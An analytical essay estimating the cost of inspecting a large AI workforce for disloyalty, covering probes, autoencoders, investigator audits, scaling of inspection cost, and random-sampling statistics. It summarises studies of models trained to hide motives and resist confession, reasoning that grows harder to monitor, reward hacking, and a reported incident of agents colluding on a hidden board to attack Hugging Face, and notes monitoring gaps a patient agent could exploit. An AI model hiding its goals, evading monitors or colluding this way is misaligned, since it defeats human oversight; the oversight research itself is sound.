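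Sampling may miss brief thoughts. Suppose a delegate thinks about betraying the regime for 100 tokens a day, and that a description would always reveal this. If the regime reads one activation in 10,000, it has about a 1% chance of catching the thought each day and a 97% chance over a year. If the delegate makes its plan once and never returns to it, the chance stays at 1%. The problem showed up in a test of whether Claude would blackmail an engineer. Claude sometimes wrote openly that it suspected a test, but the descriptions showed that suspicion less often than the written text did, and the researchers had read only 50 random tokens from each long response.

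Suspicion of this kind matters to a regime that relies on staged loyalty tests. Anthropic reports that descriptions showed Claude suspecting a test in 16% of the runs of an exercise about destructive coding, although Claude never wrote that it did. The figure was 26% on a well-known set of coding problems and below 1% in ordinary user conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider these figures useful for comparing tests, but not for measuring how strongly the model believes it is in one. A regime could use them to discard staged situations that its delegates recognize as tests.

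The closest thing to a test of detection was an auditing game. Researchers had trained a small Claude model to do whatever it believed an automated grader would reward, and to hide this motive. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because its training data included invented research papers claiming that such graders like chocolate. An AI auditor then had to find the motive. Anthropic reports that auditors with a natural language autoencoder succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data. Auditors without one succeeded in less than 3%, even with other tools for reading the model's internals.

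That is a clear improvement on a hard task, but at least 85% of audits still failed. The result also depended on which layer the researchers read. Autoencoders trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model often revealed its odd habits but not the motive behind them, so a cautious inspector would want autoencoders for several layers, each at full price. Auditors who could search the original training text did well without any autoencoder, because they often found the invented papers almost at once. A regime that trained its own delegates could run the same search cheaply, but it would work only if their disloyalty came from something in the data.

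The verbaliser also begins as a copy of the delegate it is meant to inspect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that it may still report honestly, because training rewards it for capturing everything in the activation. They also point out that a model with a hidden trigger may be unable to describe the trigger. Staged tests can miss hidden triggers too, so an inspector couldn't count on the verbaliser to find the ones those tests miss.

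### Dictionaries of features

The sparse autoencoders mentioned in the previous section also encode activations and rebuild them, but without using words. An encoder converts the activation into a much longer list of numbers, and training keeps nearly all of them at zero for any one token. A decoder then rebuilds the activation from the few that remain. Each entry in the list is called a feature, and researchers work out what it stands for by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. One feature might respond to flattery and another to French.

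Most of the computation goes into building the dictionary. Gemma Scope, an early large set of dictionaries that Google DeepMind released in 2024 for its Gemma 2 models, took about 15% of the computation used to train the 9-billion-parameter model in that family. For Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025 for the next family, the company stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters. The example delegates would produce 110 petabytes in under two minutes if the regime saved the activations of a single layer.

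If a toolkit for the example delegates also took 15% of the computation used to train a version, it would take 1.5e26 FLOP, or about 0.05% of the computation all the delegates use for a year's work. The training figure was a generous allowance, so this one is too. But with the 10,000 job types from the previous section, a separate toolkit for each would take nearly five times as much computation as all the delegates' work in a year, so inspectors would have to adapt one toolkit to many versions.

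Using the finished toolkit on live delegates costs extra:

*computation per token ≈ 2 × width × number of features*

for the encoder on one layer. With 100,000 features this is 2e9 FLOP, or 1% of the delegate's work, and with a million features it is 10%. With many types of sparse autoencoder, an inspector who already knows which feature to watch can compute that one alone for the price of a probe. The regime would therefore use the full dictionary during research on a version, and then monitor the delegates with a short list of features.

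There is little evidence so far that the dictionary would help find a disloyal delegate. In the auditing game, sparse autoencoders did not reliably improve the success rate. They showed features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the motive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that an earlier experiment succeeded with a sparse autoencoder whose training data included the invented papers and failed with one whose data left them out. The first may have worked mainly as a way of searching for incriminating documents.

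### Audits by investigator agents

An investigator agent is an AI system that questions another model, forms a theory about it and tests the theory with more questions. It can use any of the tools above.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) introduced a collection of 56 models to measure how well such audits work. All are versions of Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictitious assistant, and each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or keeping a secret loyalty. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. Some models were trained on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with an equal number of ordinary ones. Others were trained on 40,000 invented documents that described the assistant behaving that way. Many of the models confessed when asked, so the researchers used two methods to train them not to. The stronger method penalised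 confessions as well as rewarding answers that kept the behaviour hidden. Combining the two planting methods with the two concealment methods gave four models for each behaviour.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. In each run it could write up to 25,000 tokens, not counting tool output, and then made ten guesses at the planted behaviour. Another model judged whether any guess matched. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which didn't read the target's internals. With that tool, an auxiliary model wrote many varied openings, the target continued them as raw text outside its role as an assistant, and the investigator read the results. The same approach gave no improvement when the investigator had to write the openings itself.

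Tools that read or altered activations did worse than that overall. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from demonstrations, they made almost no difference. One tool that pushed a model's activations towards honesty lowered the success rate across all models to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool that produces good clues may still not help, because the investigator may hardly use it, may fail to tell the clues from noise, or may not turn them into a correct theory.

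Reading the internals did help in Anthropic's auditing game, but investigators there had a different task. In AuditBench, an investigator could succeed by naming a behaviour, and many behaviours show up in ordinary conversation. In the auditing game, investigators had to explain why the model behaved oddly. The autoencoder helped mainly with that explanation and did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours found. Disloyalty depends on motive, so a regime may need the more expensive tools even though they look unimpressive in AuditBench.

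Researchers can use the planted behaviours to compare how well tools work on models that don't confess, and to see how concealment affects those tools. On models trained on documents, the best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs, even against the stronger concealment. On models trained on demonstrations, it helped much less, and the stronger concealment removed most of the benefit. Success would probably be lower still against a delegate that has learned to hide its goals over a long period of varied work.

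These success rates don't measure how often an audit would detect real disloyalty. Every target had a hidden behaviour, and the investigator knew there was something to find, so the tests give no false-alarm rate. An inspector who made ten guesses about a loyal delegate would still produce ten accusations. The models also displayed their behaviours fairly often, which a delegate waiting for a signal would not do. They had learned not to confess, but they weren't trying to detect an auditor or mislead it over many sessions. However, an inspection regime might get better results, because it could use a stronger investigator and run audits far longer than 25,000 tokens.

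An audit of a million tokens, counting both the investigator's work and the target's answers, takes 2e17 FLOP if the investigator is the same size as the delegates and each token takes 2e11 FLOP. A delegate processes about 1.6 billion tokens a year, so auditing it once a year would use about 0.06% as much compute as the delegate itself, monthly audits 0.8%, and daily audits about 23%. An investigator ten times as large would multiply these percentages by up to ten. Long histories add the same extra compute as they do for a monitor, although the delegate also uses that extra compute whenever it works with its whole history in context.

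At this much computation per audit, the regime could audit every delegate about once a month within a budget of 1%. Auditing a version takes even less, because one audit covers all its copies. A thousand sessions of a million tokens each would take 2e20 FLOP, less than a single delegate uses in a year. Computation therefore doesn't limit the study of a version, but nobody knows whether a thousand sessions would find much more than ten. The averages in AuditBench combine easy and hard cases. Using ordinary conversation, the investigator identified a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but excessive deference to users in only 17 of 64. Repeating an audit helps if it failed by chance, but not if the method can't elicit the behaviour at all.

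Using a different method may help more than repeating the same one. When the investigator could also read transcripts from Petri, a tool that puts a model through many invented scenarios, its overall success rate fell slightly, to 30.9%. But it found the deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, while its success with animal welfare dropped to 37 runs. A regime would therefore do better to divide its million tokens among several kinds of audit than to use them all on the one with the highest average success rate.

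The table lists these prices alongside the best available evidence. The shares are calculated for a regime that applies a given method to every delegate. The success rates come from different tasks, so we can't rank them against one another or use them directly as values of d.

| Method | Price | Share of the delegates' work | Detection evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on every layer | 1.6e6 FLOP per token | 0.0008% | A probe on one layer caught 43% of high-stakes conversations at 1% false alarms (McKenzie and colleagues) |
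| Second model reading everything | 2P FLOP per token | 100% at the delegate's size, 1% at a hundredth of it | The best reader caught 55% in the same test (McKenzie and colleagues) |
| Natural language autoencoder, one activation in 10,000 | 300 to 500 tokens per activation | 3% to 5%, or about double with a judge of equal size | Auditors found a hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, against less than 3% without it (Anthropic) |
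| Sparse autoencoder toolkit | 1.5e26 FLOP per version | 0.05% for one version a year, plus running costs | No reliable improvement in finding the same hidden motive (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues) |
| Investigator audit of a million tokens | 2e17 FLOP per audit | 0.06% if yearly, 23% if daily | Success in 35.5% to 58.0% of much shorter audits, with ten guesses each (Sheshadri and colleagues) |

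## How the cost grows as delegates become more capable

The example delegates have 100 billion active parameters, and every share calculated so far depends on that number. More capable delegates could change the shares in two ways. They may be larger, so inspectors have more numbers to process. They may also be harder to read at any size, because they write down less of their reasoning or are better at hiding it. The first effect can mostly be calculated, but measuring the second requires experiments, and few have compared models of different sizes.

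### An exponent for each method

Let P be the number of times larger a delegate is than the example delegate. (In the previous section, P was a monitor's parameter count.) The computation a delegate uses per token grows in proportion to P. If the computation for inspecting it grows as P^b, then

*verification share = starting share × P^(b − 1).*

The table starts from a share of 1%.

| b | Share after tenfold growth | Share after thousandfold growth | Growth at which inspection takes as much as the work |
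|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0.46% | 0.1% | Never |
| 1 | 1% | 1% | Never |
| 1.2 | 1.6% | 4% | 10 billion times |
| 2 | 10% | 1,000% | 100 times |

With an exponent slightly above 1, inspection would remain manageable. At b = 2, inspecting a delegate a thousand times larger takes ten times as much computation as the delegate's own work. If a regime combines several methods, each has its own exponent, and the method with the highest one eventually accounts for most of the inspection computation. A method that starts at 0.05% of a delegate's own computation with b = 2 overtakes one that stays at 1% after twentyfold growth.

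The comparison is fair only if the detection rate stays the same. An inspection that keeps its share of 1% while its detection rate falls from 50% to 5% is only a tenth as effective. So b should include any extra inspection that harder-to-read delegates require. If better training makes a delegate more capable without making it larger, P stays at 1 and only the change in readability affects the cost.

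### Why probes take a smaller share of larger models

Each layer of a standard language model has about 12 × width² parameters. Four tables of width × width numbers relate tokens to one another, and two tables four times as large process each token separately. At two FLOP per parameter, the delegate uses 24 × layers × width² FLOP per token, and a probe on every layer uses 2 × layers × width. Therefore

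*share taken by probes = (2 × layers × width) ÷ (24 × layers × width²) = 1 ÷ (12 × width).*

For a width of 10,000, this is one part in 120,000, the 0.0008% given in the previous section. The number of layers cancels out. If a delegate grows a thousandfold, with ten times as many layers, each ten times as wide, the share falls to 0.00008%, which corresponds to b = 2/3. If only the width grew, b would be 1/2, and if only the number of layers grew, it would be 1.

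Some evidence suggests that probes also detect more in larger models. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones in models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The probes did no better than chance on the smallest models, reached 70–80% accuracy on models above 7 billion parameters, and exceeded 90% on versions trained to reason. Small models may not represent deception clearly enough for a probe to detect it. The researchers also found about 20 separate directions that encoded deception in a 3-billion-parameter model and nearly 100 in two larger ones. Probing for all of them would still take little compute. But all these models are far smaller than the example delegates, and accuracy might not keep rising with size in delegates that have learned to hide deception.

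### Dictionaries that have to grow with the model

The computation needed to train a feature dictionary depends on how many features it needs, and nobody knows how many a model contains. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries on OpenAI's GPT-4 and on smaller models built in the same way. With 32 active features per token, larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error, and the error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. Their largest dictionary had 16 million features. When they replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with that dictionary's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its computation.

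They described the error with a formula of this kind, where n is the number of features:

*error = A × n^(−α) + floor.*

For GPT-4 with 32 active features, the fitted coefficients give an α of about 0.16, so halving the part of the error that depends on n, the number of features, takes about 70 times as many features. The error has a floor of about 0.2, so about a fifth of the variation among activations would remain unexplained however large the dictionary became.

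That formula came from one layer. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted a simpler version without the floor to each of 68 layers in two Gemma 2 models, using 844 published dictionaries. The exponent differed between layers, and extra features helped less in layers where activations varied in more independent ways. Zaher and colleagues suggest that the floor exists because a dictionary adds up a few straight directions, which can't exactly reproduce a curved surface. They had enough data to estimate the floor at only a few layers. If the regime required an error below the floor, no dictionary would be large enough, and b would have no finite value.

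Later results suggest, as a rough estimate, that a dictionary must grow almost in proportion to the model to explain the same share of its variation. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, trained dictionaries of about 32,000 features on models of several sizes. Dictionaries of this size explained 79.6% of the variation in a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 74.3% in an 8-billion-parameter one. In separate tests on another 8-billion-parameter model, doubling the dictionary raised the share explained by two or three percentage points. If doubling helped as much here, about two doublings would close the gap, making the dictionary about four times as large for a model nearly five times as large. This estimate combines results from different kinds of model and could easily be wrong for the example delegates.

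If the number of features grows in proportion to a delegate's parameter count P, and width grows as the cube root of P, then the work of running a full dictionary on one layer grows as P^(4/3). The previous section estimated this work at 1% of a delegate's own for 100,000 features, and the share would rise to 10% for a delegate a thousand times larger. If the number of features only had to grow in proportion to width, the work would grow as P^(2/3) and the share would fall to 0.1%. Watching only a short list of known features would avoid most of the increase in the first case.

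The computation needed to build the dictionary grows faster than the computation needed to run it. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed to finish training grew as the 0.65th power of the dictionary's size for GPT-4. The computation per token also grows in proportion to that size, so total training computation grows as the 1.65th power. If dictionaries grow in proportion to the model, b is about 2 once we include the wider layers. The toolkit that took 0.05% of the workforce's computation for one version would take about 40% after thousandfold growth, even if it covered no more layers. Koriagin and colleagues reduced storage by a factor of 8 to 64 in most of their tests, with little loss of quality, by storing a limited set of activations and training on them repeatedly. With this method, inspectors would run the delegate on less text, but training the dictionary itself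 would take just as much computation.

Inspectors may also need tools that cover many layers at once, because a model can spread one feature over several of them. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes tools in which features read at one layer help to rebuild the numbers at that layer and later ones. This means computing 3,240 pairs of layers for a model with 80 layers, and about 320,000 for a model with 800. Done naively, the computation grows with the square of the number of layers, but McDougall and colleagues reduced it to roughly linear growth by skipping features that are zero.

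When a model grows a thousandfold, its layers increase only tenfold, so the square of the number of layers grows only a hundredfold. With a fixed number of features per layer, b is 1 for the naive calculation and 2/3 for the sparse one. If the features in each layer grow in proportion to the model, b rises to 2 and 5/3. The sparse method doesn't reduce the number of parameters in the tool, which still grows with the square of the number of layers, and those parameters have to fit in memory. McDougall and colleagues trained one such tool on all layers of their two smallest models, which have 270 million and 1 billion parameters. For models of up to 27 billion parameters, they trained a related tool on just four layers.

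### How large a reader must be

If a second model reads the delegates' text, the exponent b depends on how fast that reader has to grow as the delegates do. If a reader of fixed size remains good enough, b is zero and the share shrinks. If the reader has to stay at a tenth of the delegate's size, b is 1 and the share stays at 10%. If small readers fall further behind as delegates grow, the reader has to grow faster than the delegates, and b is above 1 until the two are the same size.

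*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) models oversight as a game between two players with ratings like those in chess. The overseer's chance of success depends on the difference between the two ratings. If each tenfold increase in size adds the same number of points to either player's rating, the overseer's chance of success stays the same as long as the ratio of the players' sizes does, so b = 1. But in the model, a player's rating stops rising once it has mastered the task, and a larger overseer is then no better than a smaller one.

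In one experiment, AI judges became less accurate as the agents they judged got larger. *FormalJudge* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested models of 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters as both agents and judges, in every combination. The judges had to recognise when an agent had made up a result instead of admitting failure. Their accuracy fell from 78–85% on the smallest agents to 62–71% on the largest; guessing would give 50%. Smaller judges did worse than larger ones, and letting a judge reason in writing before its verdict did not reliably help.

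Results were much better when the judge answered simple yes-or-no questions about the agent's record and a program that checks logical proofs combined the answers. In a travel example, the judge extracts the date a flight arrives and the date a hotel booking begins, and the program finds that the booking starts a day too early. This method stayed at 91–96% accuracy for agents of every size, and even a 7-billion-parameter judge exceeded 90% on the 72-billion-parameter agents. These figures measure agreement with a panel of three stronger models, which could itself be wrong. The method also catches only agents that have broken a rule, and a disloyal delegate that is still waiting to act may not have broken any.

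In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) also found that instructions mattered more than the size of the model doing the reading. Nine models read short exchanges and judged whether an assistant had revealed another customer's data. In the easiest cases, the assistant gave the wrong type of answer, such as a blood group instead of a delivery address. A 20-line program caught all of these, but the models averaged 60.9% accuracy. More capable models were not detectably better, although a sample of nine would reveal only a large difference. Telling the models to check whether the answer was the right kind of value raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%. The task was simple and artificial, so these results may be a poor guide to how well models detect subtle disloyalty.

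Yet no reader can detect a difference that the text doesn't contain. For a reader that sees one transcript at a time, Xu states the limit as

*balanced accuracy ≤ 1/2 + 1/2 × TV.*

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of violations the reader blocks and the share of harmless cases it approves. TV, the total variation distance, measures how different the two kinds of transcript are. It is 0 if they have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. If disloyal delegates write just as loyal ones do, TV is 0 and a reader of any size can only guess.

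Comparing many runs can reveal a difference that no single transcript shows. Suppose inspectors compare what a delegate does when it believes it is being watched with what it does when it believes it isn't, and the distance between the two patterns is ε. Xu shows that reliable detection takes a number of runs proportional to 1/ε². If ε shrinks as P^(−r), the inspectors need P^(2r) times as many runs, each with P times the computation, so

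*b = 1 + 2r.*

If the exponent b in the first table is 1.2, the difference between watched and unwatched behaviour halves when the delegate grows a thousandfold. If b is 2, the difference becomes about 32 times smaller. None of these experiments measured r, and the AuditBench models can't be used to estimate it because they are all versions of one 70-billion-parameter model.

### When less of the reasoning appears in writing

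Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a monitor that reads it may catch plans that the answer conceals. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reports that Astra's reasoning was less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The evidence came largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely overall to violate security and safety restrictions, so a model can behave better on average while becoming harder to check. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind similarly called its Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than past models but still found its reasoning legible.

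These comparisons don't give an exponent, because successive models may differ in design and training as well as in size. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses a looped design, which passes a token through the same layers repeatedly, allowing more reasoning between written words. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. Several safety experts told Fortune that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further. If each token went through the layers ten times, the delegate would use about ten times as much computation per token, and a text reader's computation relative to the delegate's would fall to a tenth of its previous level. This apparent saving would leave the reader seeing a smaller part of what the delegate had computed. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that monitoring may remain useful on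 hard tasks, because a model may be unable to complete them without writing down its reasoning. That protection weakens as models learn to do harder tasks without writing.

Training can have the same effect even when nobody teaches the model to hide anything. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained models with rewards that contradicted their instructions. In one task, the instructions set a word limit but the training rewarded answers that exceeded it. The trained models reasoned mainly about staying within the limit, then wrote up to three times as many words as it allowed. Across all tasks, a monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the responses that exploited the faulty reward. On two detection scores that also penalise false alarms, where 1 is perfect, the monitor averaged 0.13 and 0.17. A larger monitor would have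 no additional evidence to use when the reasoning contains no sign of the exploit.

### Limiting a stronger agent without fully understanding it

Weaker overseers may still be able to limit the harm a stronger delegate does. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, propose a method in which the agent suggests several actions and gives each a score, U, for how useful it expects the action to be. One option is always a cautious fallback, such as doing nothing or deferring to someone else. The overseers score every option too, and the system adds up how far their scores for each action differ from their scores for the fallback. With Δ for that total, it chooses the action with the highest value of

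*U − λΔ.*

A higher λ gives the overseers' concerns more weight. After each action, the system observes the loss, ℓ, which is 0 for a harmless result and up to 1 for a violation, and adjusts λ:

*new λ = old λ + η × (ℓ − α).*

Here α is the violation rate that the operator will accept, and η sets the size of each adjustment. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss converges to at most α, even if an adversary chooses the situations. Weaker overseers kept a deliberately misaligned stronger agent close to the chosen rate in a modified version of SWE-bench, a test that uses real software problems. The method also stayed close to its targets in MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text games that tracks unethical choices.

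If five overseers were each a hundredth of the delegate's size and each read everything the delegate wrote once, their verification share would be about 5%. Having the delegate propose several actions instead of one would take more computation. If the overseers could stay the same size as delegates grew, their exponent would be zero.

The proof assumes that a safe fallback is always available and that someone observes the loss after every action. But a patrol drone in mid-flight may have no safe way to do nothing, and a violation that nobody notices would count as a success and lower λ. The guarantee also covers only the average, so a target of 0.1% permits one violation in a thousand actions, and even a single violation may be too many for a regime that fears a coup. A patient delegate could even benefit from the adjustment rule, because λ falls slightly after every harmless action and the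 overseers' objections would count for less by the time it did something harmful.

### Measured exponents and guesses

The measured exponents above describe how a dictionary's error or amount of training data changes with its size. None describes how much more inspection a more capable delegate needs to keep the detection rate constant, which is the figure the regime would need. The values of b therefore have very different kinds of support.

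| Method | b | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on every layer | 2/3 | Arithmetic, if layers and width grow together |
| Reader at a fixed fraction of the delegate's size | 1 | Arithmetic, but it is a guess that the fraction can stay fixed |
| Full dictionary on one layer | 4/3 | Guess, from rough comparisons of small models |
| Building that dictionary | About 2 | Measured growth in training tokens, combined with the same guess |
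| Sparse multi-layer tool | 5/3 | Reported linear growth with layers, combined with the same guess |
| Comparing watched and unwatched runs | 1 + 2r | Mathematical result, with no measurement of r |

### Better inspectors and more readable delegates

The advances that produce more capable delegates also produce more capable models to inspect them with, and better methods can help more than larger models, as with the proof-checking judge. If a new method needed a tenth of the computation for the same detection rate, it would offset a 100,000-fold increase in the delegates' size at b = 1.2, but only a tenfold increase at b = 2. At b = 2, the regime would therefore keep needing such improvements.

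The regime can also choose delegates whose reasoning is easy to read, as Forethought suggested. Davies and Bearman recommend five indicators that would help it choose. They cover access to a model's reasoning and details of its design, how easily people can follow the reasoning, whether the reasoning matches the computation behind the answer, how many harmful actions the monitor misses, and how much the monitor gains from seeing the reasoning as well as the actions. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes an early-warning measure based on whether a human could follow the reasoning, but it doesn't test models that deliberately hide something.

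Readability is worth some loss of efficiency. Suppose a readable delegate needs 10% more computation than a less readable one to do the same work, and inspecting it takes another 1%. The total is about 111% of the computation the less readable delegate needs before inspection. The regime should then prefer the readable delegate whenever inspecting the other to the same standard would take more than about 11%. These figures are invented, because there is no good measurement of how much capability a developer gives up by insisting on readability. Davies and Bearman point out that companies may hesitate to accept that loss unless their competitors do the same, but a regime without rivals wouldn't have this problem.

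Training can also make reasoning more informative. Yan and Hewitt had a language model work out what the faulty reward favoured, then added that description to the training inputs. The trained models began to mention the reward in their reasoning, and detection scores rose by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. Penalising a model for suspicious reasoning is riskier. Davies and Bearman warn that it may teach the model to hide its intentions while still acting on them. A regime that repeatedly discarded model versions with poor readability scores might create a weaker form of the same pressure, so it would need some tests that never influenced training or selection.

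## Full inspection or random sampling: how many delegates to check and how often

A regime could give every delegate a million-token audit about once a month using 1% of the delegates' computation. Deeper inspections take much more computation, too much to run on every delegate, but the regime could inspect a random sample instead. The sample size it needs depends mainly on how many delegates are disloyal.

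Let M again be the number of delegates, m the number who are disloyal and d the detection rate. A randomly drawn delegate is disloyal with probability m/M, so one inspection catches a traitor with probability dm/M. If inspections succeed or fail independently, all n of them miss with probability (1 − dm/M)^n. Therefore

*chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − dm/M)^n ≈ 1 − exp(−ndm/M).*

Meat inspectors use the same formula. FSIS's *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* (2020), a table from the US Food Safety and Inspection Service, gives it with the violation rate in place of dm/M. For a 95% chance, ndm/M has to be about 3 (the natural logarithm of 20), so

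*n ≈ 3M ÷ (dm).*

The table applies this to the example regime's billion delegates, assuming a 50% detection rate. The last column shows how long the whole workforce would take to use as much computation as the audits, at 2e17 FLOP per audit.

| Disloyal delegates | Audits for a 95% chance of catching one | Equivalent working time of all delegates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 6,000 | 0.12 seconds |
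| 1,000 | 6 million | 2 minutes |
| 10 | 600 million | 3.3 hours |
| 1 | 6 billion | 33 hours |

Sampling saves a great deal of work in the first two rows but very little in the third, where the auditors would have to inspect more than half the workforce. The formula assumes they can draw the same delegate twice. Without repeats, about 520 million audits would be enough. A small sample would almost certainly miss a lone traitor. Six million audits would have a 0.3% chance of catching one, and auditing all billion delegates once would have only a 50% chance. Five full rounds would raise the chance to 97% if each round's result were independent of the others.

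### Large workforces and small plots

The size of the workforce enters the formula only through the disloyal share, m/M. If 0.1% of delegates are disloyal, 6,000 audits are enough whether there are ten million delegates or a billion, because each draw has the same chance of picking a disloyal one. A regime that feared only widespread disloyalty could therefore let its workforce grow a hundredfold without more audits.

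That reassures the regime only if a plot needs a certain share of the delegates, and it may need a certain number instead. If a thousand well-placed delegates could seize the regime's communications, the regime would have to inspect a sample of 0.6% of the workforce, and the verification share would stay constant as delegates multiplied. If ten could do it, the sample would be about 60%.

Nuclear inspectors choose their samples with this in mind. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute Testing*, describe the measure that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses, which is the chance of finding at least one falsified item when enough items have been falsified to yield a "significant quantity" of nuclear material. The regime could likewise set m to the size of the smallest group able to do serious damage.

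Inspectors should expect plotters to use as few delegates as possible. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA’s inspection sampling plans* models a cheat who empties as few containers as possible. That number depends on how much each container holds, and so does the sample size inspectors need. Delegates differ in power as containers differ in mass, so a plot that would take a thousand tax assessors might take only three commanders of drone fleets. A sample size based on the average delegate would be far too small to reliably detect a plot by those three.

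### What a clean sample shows

NAPPO, the North American Plant Protection Organization, warns that sampling can never prove that a pest is absent, only that it is rarer than some level. *Monitoring of chronic wasting disease (CWD) (IV)*, a report on a fatal disease of deer, calls that level the minimum detectable prevalence. If enough animals are tested to give a 95% chance of finding a case when 10% are infected, and every test is negative, we can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 10% are infected. Similarly, if 6,000 audits flag nobody, the regime can conclude with the same confidence that fewer than a million delegates are disloyal. If 500,000 were disloyal, the audits would still flag nobody 22% of the time.

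*Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens* notes that a single positive result doesn't show that the disease has passed the chosen threshold. In the regime's audits, a positive may not show that even one delegate is disloyal. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, 6,000 audits would flag about 60 loyal delegates, and a million traitors in the workforce would add only three more flags.

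*Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* describes a method for such cases, in which researchers set a cut-off for the number of positive tests and conclude that the disease is rare if the count doesn't exceed it. The regime could do the same, but it would need about 450,000 audits to have a 95% chance of noticing a million traitors and a 5% risk of a mistaken alarm. It would also have to know the false-alarm rate of individual audits to within a few hundredths of a percentage point.

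Re-examining the flagged delegates would usually take less computation. If the second examination uses 100 times as much computation per delegate as the first, a 1% false-alarm rate only doubles the total. This assumes that the second examination can tell a traitor from a false alarm, and the evidence on existing audits gives little reason to assume it can.

Clean results also go out of date. Veterinary calculations of whether a herd is free of disease allow for the chance that an infection has arrived since the last test. Delegates might change as they gain experience or are updated to a new version, so sampling has to continue.

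### From sample size to time

Let r be the number of audits per delegate per year, carried out at random moments. (In the previous section, r was an exponent.) The regime then catches traitors at a rate of rdm a year, which gives

*average time to the first catch = 1 ÷ (rdm).*

Auditing a billion delegates once a year means starting about 32 audits every second. If an audit detects a disloyal delegate 50% of the time, finding the first one would take about a minute on average if a million were disloyal, 17.5 hours if a thousand were, 73 days if ten were, and two years if only one was.

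The timing of audits has to be unpredictable. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) recommends random audits alongside those triggered by suspicious behaviour, because agents may learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny. But if audits were entirely random and averaged one per delegate a year, 37% of delegates would go a whole year without one. The regime could prevent most of these year-long gaps by auditing each delegate once every calendar year, on a date the delegate can't predict.

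An average can hide a large risk. The chance that a group stays uncaught for a time t is

*exp(−rdmt).*

With yearly audits, a thousand plotters have a 25% chance of going undetected for a day and less than a 2% chance for three days. Ten plotters have a 91% chance of going undetected for a week.

Whether that is long enough depends on how fast they can act. If a plot takes time t to prepare, setting r to about 3 ÷ (dmt) gives a 95% chance of catching someone before it is ready. The next table shows the audits this would require, again assuming a million tokens per audit and a 50% detection rate.

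| Plotters | Preparation time | Audits per delegate per year | Verification share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 days | 0.07 | 0.005% |
| 1,000 | 1 day | 2.2 | 0.14% |
| 1,000 | 1 hour | 53 | 3.3% |
| 10 | 30 days | 7.3 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 1 day | 219 | 14% |
| 10 | 1 hour | 5,260 | 330% |

Catching a slow or large plot takes little auditing, but catching a small group that can act within a day takes much more. The one-hour rows are also optimistic, because an audit of a million tokens takes 5.6 hours at 50 tokens a second. The regime could shorten this by questioning many copies of the delegate at once, but the auditor would then be less able to base each question on the last answer.

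The calculation counts only audits during the preparation. Delegates that were disloyal long before that would have faced earlier audits too, which improves the regime's chances if those audits could detect a disloyal delegate that was still waiting to act.

### The counts from the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a real group of this kind broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The group consisted of AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

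If every inspection of a participant detected them, inspecting five randomly chosen board users would have found at least one of the 700 participants with about 99% probability, since the chance of missing them all was (5/12)^5, or about 1%. If inspections detected participants only half the time, five would have found at least one with 82% probability, and nine would have been needed to reach 95%.

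An inspector who didn't know about the message board would have had to sample from all the agents in the tests. METR says only that there were tens of thousands. If there were 30,000, the 700 participants made up 2.3% of the total, and the inspector would have had to check about 130 agents at random for a 95% chance of finding one, assuming the inspections never missed a participant.

Many more inspections would have been needed at the start, when there was more time to act on the result. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted on the board. Finding one of them among 30,000 would have taken about 1,700 perfect inspections, and would have revealed only forbidden communication, because the attack was still more than two days away. On the day of the attack, the share of active board users taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%. At 20%, five perfect inspections would have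 found a participant only 67% of the time.

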